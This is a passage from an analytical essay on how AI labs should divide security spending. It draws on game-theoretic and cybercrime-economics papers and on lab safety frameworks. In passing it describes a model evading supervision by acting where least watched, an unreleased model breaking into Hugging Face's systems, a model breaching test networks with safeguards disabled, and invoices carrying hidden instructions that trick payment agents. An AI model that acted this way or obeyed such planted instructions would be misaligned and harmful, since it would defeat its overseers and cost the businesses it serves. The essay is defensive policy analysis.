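| Equal marginal returns | 18.0, 12.0, 0 | 249.5 | 200 |
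| Worst loss first | 0, 0, 30 | 332.1 | 172.1 |
| In proportion to the starting loss | 8.3, 5.0, 16.7 | 274.2 | 184.0 |

The first two splits have different goals. The marginal-returns rule minimises the sum of the losses, which is right if all three threats can strike independently. If one attacker will pick one of them, it is right to minimise the largest loss, as the weakest-point rule does.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, made the same distinction between risks from chance and risks from an adversary. They found that the best policy against chance was to concentrate money on the sites where it had the most impact, while the best policy against an adversary was to spread it so as to lower the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Spending in proportion to risk, which they describe as common practice, was best in neither case. In the table, by contrast,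 the weakest-point rule is the one that concentrates all the effort, on C, because C starts so far above the others. With a larger budget, A would start to receive effort after about 139 units and B after about 246.

A lab may not know whether its threats are independent or an attacker is choosing among them. The weakest-point split adds 82.6 to the loss if the threats are independent, while the marginal-returns split adds 27.9 if an attacker is choosing. If those were the only two options, the lab would have to be about 75% sure that it faced a choosing attacker for the weakest-point split to be the better choice. That percentage is specific to this example, but the same comparison is easy to make for any set of estimates.

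The weakest-point rule does have the practical advantage of needing less information. In the previous section, a lab misallocated more than half its budget because it assumed that k for threat C was 0.005 when it was 0.02. Under the weakest-point rule, the same mistake wouldn't affect the allocation. Even with the higher k, 30 units only reduce the loss from C to about 110, which is still more than the loss from A, so all the effort should go to C either way. The lab only has to know which remaining loss is the largest, but if it gets that wrong, it may spend everything on the wrong threat.

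### When the attacker wants something else

So far we have assumed that the attacker wants to hurt the lab as much as possible. But a foreign intelligence service that steals a model may care much more about having the model than about the lab's losses. Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) studies a defender who spreads resources over several sites before an attacker with different values chooses one. The defender should still push the attacker's best available payoff as low as possible, which means protecting the site most attractive to the attacker, even if an attack on another site would do more harm.

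Suppose A is theft, and the attacker values it at 300 although the lab would lose only 100. The attacker values C at 200, the same as the lab's loss. The lab should now spend about 5.3 units on A and 24.7 on C, which makes each worth about 177 to the attacker. In Powell's solution, the attacker then strikes whichever of the equally good targets hurts the defender least. Here that is A, where the lab's expected loss is about 59. The tie is resolved this way because the lab could always make A slightly more attractive by moving a little effort from A to C.

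Another unit spent on A would triple the lab's expected loss, because the attacker would then prefer C. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, found that any asset, however important, can be "too secure" given the protection elsewhere. In Bier's analysis, a defender can even do better by throwing resources away than by adding them to a target that is already strong.

Knife-edge results like this hold only if the defender knows exactly what the attacker wants. In Bier's model, the attacker sees the defences and knows its own preferences, but the defender has only a probability distribution over those preferences. Bier objects that earlier models told defenders to concentrate everything on one defence. Nobody would advise the United States to spend its whole security budget on smallpox, Bier argues, since an attacker may not have the virus or may fear that the epidemic would spread to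 its own people. A defender who is unsure hedges, and if it protects two assets, the next dollar must reduce the expected loss by the same amount on either one, counting how that dollar changes the odds of each being attacked.

This brings back much of the marginal-returns rule. The less a lab knows about what its attackers want, the less it can predict how they will respond to a change in its defences, and the closer their choice of target comes to chance. In Bier's model, it can still be right to leave a low-value target undefended when the budget is tight, even if an attack on it is certain to succeed. The all-or-nothing split in the table therefore depends on the lab being confident about its opponent, and few labs have much reason to be.

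Bier also concludes that the defender does better to make the allocation public than to keep it secret. Defences can influence an attacker's choice of target only if the attacker can see them. This reasoning applies to how much protection each target has. A lab gains nothing by publishing the details of how to get past that protection.

### Letting attacks reveal the weakest link

A defender may also be wrong about its own weak points. Böhme and Moore (2010) model this problem in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. A firm owns an asset that attackers can reach in n ways. The firm knows what each countermeasure costs because vendors bill for it, but it can only roughly estimate how much each attack would cost the attacker. It ranks the attacks by estimated cost, from lowest to highest. The true costs vary around those estimates, and a parameter σ sets how widely.

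The game then runs in rounds:

1. The firm decides which attacks to defend against.
2. The attacker, who knows the true costs, takes the cheapest undefended one, but only if it is profitable.
3. The firm sees which attack succeeded and can block it in the next round.

Böhme and Moore compared a firm that must choose all its defences at the start with one that can add more later. In their main example there are 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million that earns 5%. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each further one $1,000 more. A successful attack costs the firm $25,000.

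| Uncertainty σ | All at the start: defences | Rounds with an attack | Return on spending | Adding later: initial defences | Rounds with an attack | Return on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

If a firm knows what each attack would cost, eleven defences are enough, because the twelfth attack costs $26,000, more than the attacker would gain if that gain equals the firm's loss. If the firm is slightly uncertain about these costs and has only one chance to choose its defences, it buys an extra one in case an attack that looks expensive turns out to be cheap. When the uncertainty (σ) reaches 4, such a firm buys no defences, because it would be guessing and the attacker would almost always find a cheap way around whatever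 it bought.

A firm that can add defences later starts with fewer and learns from attacks which ones it missed. At σ = 1 it suffers more attacks than a firm that commits at the start, but it earns a higher return because it doesn't pay for defences it didn't need. At σ = 4 defending is worthwhile only if the firm can add defences in response to attacks. Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy rather than signs of incompetence. However, if countermeasures need a large initial outlay that the firm can't recover, they find that moderate uncertainty favours buying more of them early.

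For some kinds of AI misuse, it is reasonable for a lab to focus on the weak points that people are actually exploiting. Nobody can list in advance every wording that will trick a model into helping with a scam. Each success does limited harm, and the lab can see many of them in its logs and block the method the next day. Guarding against a thousand imagined tricks before launch would waste effort that the lab could direct much better after the first week of use.

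### When the first attack is the last

Waiting works in the model because an attack takes 2.5% of the asset and the firm can continue to the next round. Based on the published returns, at σ = 1, adding defences later reduces the firm's spending from about $18,600 to $15,400 a round and raises its losses from attacks from about $600 to $1,500. If each attack cost the firm about $90,000, which is still less than a tenth of the asset, and everything else stayed the same, the advantage would disappear.

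Many of the harms that worry AI labs are far beyond that point. A lab whose model weights have been stolen can find and fix the flaw that allowed the theft, but the thief still has a copy. After a successful biological attack, the lab would learn which safeguard had failed, but the harm would be catastrophic and fall mostly on other people. Böhme and Moore say they count only the firm's private costs, so even a policy of waiting that is best for the firm may be bad for everyone else.

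The defender must also notice the attack. Spammers and card thieves leave plenty of evidence, but a spy who copies a file and disappears may leave none, and then the lab suffers the loss without learning from it.

A lab can learn some of what a real attack would teach it, without the damage, by paying people to attack it. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated model to the security work that software makers do before release, when they can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Such testing keeps the useful part of Böhme and Moore's argument, that evidence about the weakest link should come before most of the spending. Its value is limited by the testers, who may have less skill and patience than a foreign government. For threats that a lab could not survive even once, it seems wiser to spend on defenses early and accept that some of the money will go to the wrong place.

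### Accidents do not choose targets

A power-grid agent that accidentally overloads a line does not choose that failure because the lab spent little on preventing it. Applying the weakest-point rule to accidents would direct effort to the largest one and leave cheap, easy repairs undone.

Most budgets have to cover both kinds of risk. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) shows that if a defender spends something on each, the last dollar must do equal good against attackers and against nature. So the marginal-returns rule determines the split between the two groups, and the weakest-point rule applies within the group an attacker chooses from.

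In the three-threat example, suppose A and C are an attacker's two options and B is an accident. The lab's loss is then B plus the larger of A and C. The best split of 30 units is about 22.7 on B and 7.3 on C, at which point one more unit on either would reduce the loss by about 0.96. Threat A, which got the most effort when all three were independent, now gets none. Reducing A would still take little effort, but it wouldn't lower the loss because the attacker would use C anyway.

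Unlike accidents, attackers can also respond to a defence by trying harder. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, the chance of damage is a/[10(a + d + c)], where a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's spending and c is the target's initial security. Suppose c is 1 and success is worth 100 to the attacker. The attacker puts in about 2.2 units of effort if the defender spends nothing and 2.5 units if the defender spends 1.5, and gives up only when spending reaches 9. The first 1.5 units of defence lower the chance of damage from 6.8% to 5.0%, but would have lowered it to 4.6% if the attacker had not reacted. For this reason, a lab that estimates a safeguard's value from attacks made before the safeguard existed will tend to overrate it.

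Some threats can be either accidental or adversarial. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, gives the example of disease, since an epidemic can come from an attack or from nature and the same public health measures work against both. Misalignment is similarly ambiguous. A model with slightly wrong goals that causes harm by mistake resembles an accidental threat, while one that understands its supervision and looks for the least watched place to act is a well-placed adversary. A lab that doesn't know which kind it has built can't simply apply one rule to misalignment, and the 75% calculation above is closer to the decision it faces.

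### The price of raising every minimum

A lab can use the weakest-point rule to decide where to spend its next dollar, but not whether the whole programme is worth paying for. Suppose one attacker a year takes the easiest of several routes, all equally easy at first. Without any spending, the attack succeeds half the time and each success does $10 million of damage, so the expected loss is $5 million. Spending $500,000 on a route halves the chance of success there. With four routes, the lab can treat them all for $2 million and cut the expected loss by $2.5 million. With twenty, treating them all costs $10 million for the same reduction, and treating only nineteen costs $9.5 million and saves nothing, because the attacker takes the untreated route.

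Bier reaches the same conclusion for a defender who can't tell which of N similar targets the attacker prefers. Each has a one in N chance of being attacked, and as N grows that chance becomes too small to justify protecting any of them. Defence is worthwhile only when the defender can concentrate on a few targets that are much more attractive than the rest.

A low minimum for security spending can still be worth having across many firms. Hastings and Sethumadhavan simulated ransomware gangs attacking about 5,000 organisations in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (2025). They found that making every organisation spend at least 2% of its resources on security worked better than letting each choose what was best for itself, and they read this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game. But the gain came from coordinating separate defenders, so the result doesn't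 apply to a single lab.

A lab with too many routes to defend may do better to spend on reducing their number. Each copy of the weights it deletes, and each employee account from which it removes unneeded access, is one less place that has to meet the minimum. When targets are numerous, Bier also suggests making attacks less worthwhile wherever they happen, for instance through the threat of retaliation. A lab might do this by checking customers' identities before giving them access to its most capable models, so that anyone who misuses one risks prosecution whichever safeguard they get past.

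## The view that attackers must overcome the sum of defences

On the sum-of-defences view, a lab should mainly try to make attacks by every route less worthwhile at once, as identity checks do. Most attackers want to make money, so a lab needs only to make attacks unprofitable, even if some holes stay open. Anything that uses up an attacker's time or money helps, at any stage of the attack.

### Why most badly protected people go unharmed

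In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out that two billion internet users can't each have an attacker studying their weaknesses, because there aren't enough attackers. By one estimate, 20% of users choose a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and nearly everyone uses the same password for several accounts. If attackers always found the weakest point, they would rob at least a fifth of all users, but far fewer are robbed.

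In their model, an attacker tries one method on a large number of people, N, without knowing any of them. Let pᵢ be the chance that person i falls for it, Gᵢ the attacker's gain if that happens, s the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud, and C the cost of reaching all N people. The attacker's profit is

(1 − s)(p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C

The attacker chooses the most profitable method and gives up on any that loses money. Each person's effort lowers their own p, so the attacker's income depends on everyone's combined effort. An attacker who targets one person instead looks for that person's weakest point, so even a slight weakness matters. But attacking people one at a time costs far more per person than attacking them all at once.

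For example, a thief who knows the name of your dog might get into your bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the few accounts they open are worth. The thief can't tell in advance which users are careless, so other people's caution keeps the careless ones safe. However, once someone is careful enough to resist a method, being more careful doesn't reduce the thief's income any further. Florêncio and Herley therefore call the defence a non-linear sum of efforts.

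An attack can also fail because the average victim has too little worth stealing, or because other criminals have already emptied the same accounts. The provider's checks follow the best-shot rule, since a fraud fails if any one check catches it.

### A break-even case

Suppose a criminal sends companies invoices with hidden instructions for the AI agents that pay the companies' bills. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds and yields $2,000, so an attempt brings in $2 on average. If each attempt costs $5, the criminal loses an average of $3 per attempt and will stop, even though some companies would have paid. If each attempt costs $0.50, the criminal makes an average of $1.50 and will carry on.

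The table shows what some countermeasures would do to the $0.50 attack.

| Countermeasure | Average value of an attempt | Cost of an attempt | Criminal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Halve the success rate | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Add $0.60 to the cost of each attempt | $2.00 | $1.10 | $0.90 |
| Do both | $1.00 | $1.10 | −$0.10 |
| Recover 80% of the stolen money | $0.40 | $0.50 | −$0.10 |

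Neither halving the success rate nor adding 60 cents to the cost stops the criminal on its own, but doing both does. Recovering most of the money also stops the criminal, although the agents remain just as easy to trick.

This suggests that a deployer should spend wherever a dollar most reduces the attacker's profit, and stop once the attack clearly loses money. Returns fall steadily on Gordon and Loeb's curves, but not here. Adding 60 cents to the criminal's costs saves the companies nothing if the attacks continue, but it prevents all their losses from the attacks if the success rate has already halved. Once the attack is unprofitable, further spending against it achieves nothing. So, as with other lumpy projects, a deployer should compare whole packages of measures, and leave some margin in case its estimates are wrong.

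The best place to spend may be far from the flaw that an attacker exploits. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argues that stealing bank passwords is easy but turning them into money is hard. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule", someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that the bank can't recall. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the thief's income depends on the supply of mules, not passwords. A deployer could get a similar effect by holding an agent's first payment to any new supplier for a few days.

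The available evidence on criminals' incomes fits this account. According to Herley, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

### Rare targets are hard to find

Some attacks need separate work on each victim, such as researching where someone went to school in order to answer a security question. This is too much work to do for everybody, so an attacker has to guess who is worth the trouble. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to be profitable. Herley calculates that the attacker must find some visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. By comparison, a mammogram is only about 14 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for one without.

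The problem gets worse quickly as profitable victims become rarer. Suppose a sign is right nine times in ten when one person in 100 would be a profitable victim. If only one in 100,000 would be, the same sign is right about 0.9% of the time, by Bayes' theorem. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives 0.09%, using an approximation that breaks down for a sign this reliable. The paper also shows that, for the same reason, as profitable victims become rarer, attackers can profitably attack a sharply falling share of those who remain.

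Herley uses this to decide which attacks a defender can ignore. Everyone has to defend against attacks that a criminal can automate and send to millions of people. Defenders may be able to ignore attacks that need work on each victim, such as spying on a screen or keyboard from nearby, especially if good victims are rare, hard to recognise or hard to make money from. Herley accepts that some of these judgments will be wrong, and says defenders should add protection where criminals are clearly profiting from an attack.

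Defenders can deliberately make good victims rarer. Herley suggests setting up fake bank accounts to waste attackers' effort. In the invoice example, the $0.50 attack would become unprofitable if fewer than one in 4,000 attempts succeeded. If criminals couldn't tell real paying agents from fake ones, a little over three fakes for every real agent would lower the rate that far.

### Attackers who are not after money

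Florêncio and Herley say that their model leaves out attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, attackers who want one particular victim, and "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled groups, many of them state-backed, that pursue a target for a long time. These exclusions matter more to a frontier lab than to the ordinary internet users in their paper, because they cover most of the people who might steal the lab's best model.

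Suppose a foreign government values a lab's newest model at $1 billion. An attempt with a 1% chance of success is then worth $10 million to the government, and the lab would have to make each attempt cost more than that to deter it. The government doesn't need to turn the model into cash, and its return doesn't depend on an average over many victims, so other labs' precautions don't protect this one. Florêncio and Herley also assume that a thief can gain at most what the victim loses, which may not be true of a stolen model.

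An ideological attacker who wants a biological weapon in order to kill people may gain no money from it, so making the attack unprofitable will not deter them. Each extra obstacle on a route still helps, because the attacker can run out of money, skill or patience, but the obstacles have to exhaust those resources to stop the attack. A lab usually knows even less about those resources than about a criminal's likely profit.

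The sum-of-defences view therefore suits a lab's work against fraud, spam and other misuse for profit. A state that tries to steal model weights has chosen the lab as its target, so the weakest-link models in the previous section describe the lab's position better in that case.

### The price of deterrence

If an attacker does respond to costs, the lab has to decide whether deterrence is worth paying for. In Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, the defender commits to a level of protection first. The attacker sees it and then makes as many attempts as it likes, at a cost of c each, for a single prize G. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of a breach after y attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^y. The attacker makes no attempts at all once

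s ≤ 1 − exp(−c/G)

When the prize is much larger than the cost of an attempt, the right side is close to c/G, so the condition is almost the same as the earlier break-even condition. With a $2,000 prize, attempts that cost $5 are worthwhile only if at least about one in 400 succeeds. If attempts cost $0.50 and one in 1,000 succeeds, the attacker's best plan is to make up to about 1,390 attempts, which gives a 75% chance of getting in.

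Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching the no-attack level the price of deterrence. In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1, and 75% of attempts on an undefended system succeed. Spending z lowers that chance to 0.75/(z + 1), one of Gordon and Loeb's class I curves. Their formulas then give these results:

| Defence spending | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attacker's best number of attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's spending plus expected loss |
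|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.28 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.61 |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 7.85 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.88 |

A firm that used the Gordon-Loeb model and assumed a single attempt would spend 1.74 and expect a total cost of about 4.5. Its actual cost would be 8.61, because the attacker would respond by trying almost twice as often as against an undefended system. The firm's best choice is to spend 6.88, which is 92% of the expected loss from a single attempt on the undefended system and far above the model's 37% ceiling.

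Ebel and Mitra find that the defender's best choice may be to go "all in" and pay for full deterrence, to spend "some" and accept continued attacks, or to spend "none". The best choice can change abruptly. In another of their examples, a breach costs the firm $100,000 and earns the attacker the same, each attempt costs the attacker $10,000, and the response curve is Gordon-Loeb class II. The firm should then either deter the attacker completely or do nothing. By their formulas, it should spend about $90,000 if 79% of attempts would succeed without new protection, but nothing if 80% would.

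Near that point the two plans cost the firm almost the same, so it loses little money if it chooses the wrong one. But the chance of a breach is zero under one plan and about 94% under the other. If a breach would also hurt people outside the firm, a small error in the firm's estimates could make a large difference to them.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Majumdar and Chavan divide the defender's spending between finding flaws before attackers do and repairing the damage quickly if an attacker gets there first. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds flaws and μ the rate at which it repairs a successful attack. The attacker gains v for each unit of time inside the system and pays c for each unit of search effort, and r measures how productive that effort is. The attacker gives up when

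m × μ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c

Because the two rates multiply, doubling either one does the same amount for deterrence. Let κ be the cost of raising m by one unit and η the cost of raising μ by one unit. If both rates have to rise above their starting levels, the cheapest mix that deters the attacker is

m = √(ηθ/κ) and μ = √(κθ/η)

In one of the paper's cases, κ is 0.6, η is 1.2, both rates start at 1 and θ is about 6.67. The cheapest deterrent raises m to about 3.65 and μ to about 1.83, at a cost of 2.58. Relying only on finding flaws would cost 3.40, about a third more.

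As in Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender may do better to tolerate some attacks. Suppose an attacker inside the system causes the defender a loss of 8 per unit of time and θ is 4. The defender should add nothing if κ is at least 2 and η is at least 6, and should deter the attacker completely if κ is at most 1 or η is at most 0.25. Otherwise it should spend on one or both and accept that some attacks will succeed. For example, when κ is 1.5 and η is 2, it should fund both, and the attacker still gets in a third of the time.

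Majumdar and Chavan also ask how long it would take to close every hole. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each round of testing finds any given attack that still works with probability at least ε, and every repair succeeds and lasts. The chance that any hole remains after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t, and the expected time to close them all is at most N/ε rounds. Running ln(N/δ)/ε rounds is enough to close them all with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds give 95% confidence.

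Defenders finish much sooner when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. If each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random, blocking them all takes, on average, about 7,500 rounds when each repair blocks one attack and about 72 when each repair blocks a family of 50.

These bounds assume a fixed list of attacks, but new attacks become possible when a developer lets a model read longer documents or use more tools. Testing may eventually find each one, but there may never be a time when all of them are blocked. Later training can also undo an earlier fix. Deterring a profit-seeking attacker is easier, because searching for a working attack only has to cost more than the attacker expects to gain.

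### When AI makes attacks cheap

The advice to leave unprofitable holes open depends on what attacks cost, and AI is lowering that cost. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of AI models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help, at a median cost of $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The network had stronger security than an earlier one AISI used, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

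The test conditions favoured the model. AISI had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public version would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It reports 12 runs, the quickest of which used about $50 of computing. A criminal would also have to choose victims and turn access into money, which Herley counts as part of the cost of an attack.

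The change could still be large. Suppose, for illustration, that only one attempt in 100 would succeed against real companies. At $168 an attempt, a criminal needs more than $16,800 from each success to make a profit. If each attempt instead took $20,000 of human experts' time, the criminal would need more than $2 million. A company from which a thief could make $100,000 would therefore be profitable to attack with AI but not with human experts.

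AI may also weaken the protection people get from being one potential target among many. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs was too expensive when a person had to do it. If an AI agent can research each victim for a few cents, criminals can use methods on everyone that were once worth using only on a few selected people.

Evidence from real attacks is mixed but has recently moved in this direction. *The Sutton effect* (Grossman) reports a study by Collier, Hughes and Thomas which found that AI coding tools had so far changed the cybercrime business little. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in September 2026, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted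 attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said that AI was reducing attackers' costs, partly through cheap open models, but that they were not exploiting any new weaknesses. The break-even model would predict this, since cheaper attacks make old weaknesses profitable to exploit.

Majumdar and Chavan's calculations suggest how a defender should respond when the attacker's cost falls. The table shows this cost falling while κ stays at 0.6, η at 1.2 and the loss at 8 per unit of time.

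| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Best rate of finding flaws | Best rate of repair | Chance that the attacker gets in | Defender's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0% | 2.58 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 3.71 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 2.40 | 73% | 4.10 |

When attacks are expensive, the defender's existing protection is enough. As attacks get cheaper, the defender at first spends more on both finding and repairing flaws. When attacks become very cheap, the defender gives up on deterrence and spends mostly on removing attackers quickly. Majumdar and Chavan chose the numbers in the model to illustrate it, not to match data on real attacks.

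Relying on quick repair makes sense only if the harm grows with the time an attacker spends inside the system. That is roughly true when a criminal uses a hijacked agent to send fraudulent orders, but not when someone steals a model's weights, which may take only a few hours. For harms like that theft, cheaper attacks mean the lab has to spend more on prevention.

AI can also make defence cheaper. In the second row of the table, the cheapest deterrent costs 2.58. If the attacker's cost falls to a quarter, the cheapest deterrent costs about 7.0, but if the cost of finding flaws also falls to a quarter, it costs only about 3.0. Defenders may not get that full benefit, though. Martin's September article reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

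Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says that organisations have tolerated some vulnerabilities "for far too long" and that attackers can now exploit them at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Some of these vulnerabilities may have been reasonable to leave open when finding and exploiting them took weeks of skilled work. A lab that follows the sum-of-defences view should therefore record, for each vulnerability it leaves open, how low the cost of an attack would have to fall for exploiting it to become profitable, and review the list whenever a more capable model comes out.

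## The view that the worst outcomes come first

Under all the views described so far, a lab can accept some losses when preventing them would cost too much. People who put the worst outcomes first make an exception for losses that nobody can recover from. If criminals trick the AI agents that make a company's payments, the company can refund its customers, find the flaw and fix it. After an engineered pandemic, or once people have lost control of a powerful AI system, there may be no chance to apply what was learned. On this view, a lab should guard against harms like these first and reduce its average losses with whatever effort is left.

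### Why recovery matters

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but people can eventually recover, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential. They argue that existential risks need to be prevented because nobody can learn from the failure afterwards.

Large harms and permanent harms are not always the same. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, and the world recovered. If someone steals a copy of an AI model, the theft can't be undone, but it may matter little once better models are free to download.

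An invented example shows how much permanence can matter. Suppose each year is worth 1 unit to society. A recoverable accident has a 20% chance each year until it happens. It would wipe out that year's value, but the lab would then permanently fix the cause. An irreversible disaster has a 1% chance each year and would destroy the value of that year and every later one. A team can either prevent the accident entirely or permanently halve the yearly chance of the disaster.

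| Years counted | Gain from preventing the accident | Gain from halving the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 0.95 | 100 |

Because the lab learns from the accident, it loses at most one year's value, so preventing the accident can't be worth more than that. The disaster eliminates the value of every later year. The two options are about equally good over twenty years, and working on the disaster is much better over longer periods.

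Some people say that irreversible losses can't be averaged against recoverable ones. The table does average them, but the answer depends almost entirely on how many future years are counted. It also depends on how much the team can reduce the risk. If the team could lower the chance of disaster only from 1% to 0.999%, the gain would be about 0.1 even with no limit on the years, and preventing the accident would be the better choice.

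### What Google DeepMind concentrates on

Shah and colleagues limit their plan to harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. A lab can't wait for such harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them, so it has to prepare before it has clear evidence that models have the dangerous abilities. They call this an "evidence dilemma". They still put off more speculative risks, such as new dangers from superintelligence, and work on those where they can foresee how the abilities would arise.

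Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment because both involve an adversary, either a person or the AI system itself. Mistakes involve no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They expect the same methods to work about as well for AI. They acknowledge that severe harm from mistakes is rare partly because they set a high bar for severe harm. They still recommend some precautions, such as keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes and checking its actions automatically.

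Structural risks get less attention mainly because a single lab can rarely fix them, not because they are less severe. A gradual loss of human control over politics, for example, could be as bad as anything a misaligned model does. DeepMind's priorities therefore already take into account severity, likelihood and what a lab can achieve. A government that cared just as much about severity might reasonably put structural risks first.

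### How OpenAI decides which risks to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an AI capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path by which the capability would lead to severe harm.
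- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for the capability in a way that closely follows the risk.
- **Severe:** The harm could reach the level in the definition.
- **Net new:** Nobody could cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the process has begun.

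OpenAI sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI then requires strong safeguards before release. The Critical threshold applies to models that create a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, and requires safeguards even during development.

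OpenAI published this second version in April 2025. It dropped persuasion from the tracked risks, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. The company now deals with political manipulation through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings, so OpenAI can't test a model's ability to help with it the way it tests for biology. OpenAI put a model's abilities to act alone for long periods, copy itself and resist shutdown on the same list because it thought its accounts of how these abilities would cause harm were not yet mature enough.

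The tracked list leaves out nuclear attacks, which would clearly count as severe, so it is closer to a list of the worst outcomes that OpenAI knows how to test for. This is sensible for a policy that decides when to hold back a release, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But it would be a poor way to divide a research budget, because research may be most needed on severe risks that nobody can measure. OpenAI's research list partly deals with this problem.

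In May 2026, OpenAI returned to harmful manipulation in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which it published to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework also covers loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks.

Version 2 still appears to be in force, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it. In September, OpenAI used version 2's definition of Critical when it rated its model Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

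### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Under version 2, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI came close to doing this in August 2026. Early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Besides the two-week training pause, OpenAI stopped many research jobs until they met a stricter security standard. It moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first. The company says these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

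The halt was only partial. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and restarted a large paused run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

The episode shows that a severity threshold can redirect a lot of a lab's effort within weeks. The threshold is much less useful for deciding how to divide that effort. None of the five criteria covers how much another team or another month would lower the risk, so OpenAI can't use the framework to decide whether its next researcher should work on cybersecurity or biology.

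One part of the framework does depend on how much effort can achieve. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. OpenAI reasons that such a release would limit what its own safeguards could achieve, as in the earlier discussion of a rival's model. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the other developer.

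Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is similar, and OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has one threshold for help with known types of weapon and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. Both companies therefore prepare for known weapons first and require more as models become able to help create new ones.

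### When one catastrophe changes the value of averting another

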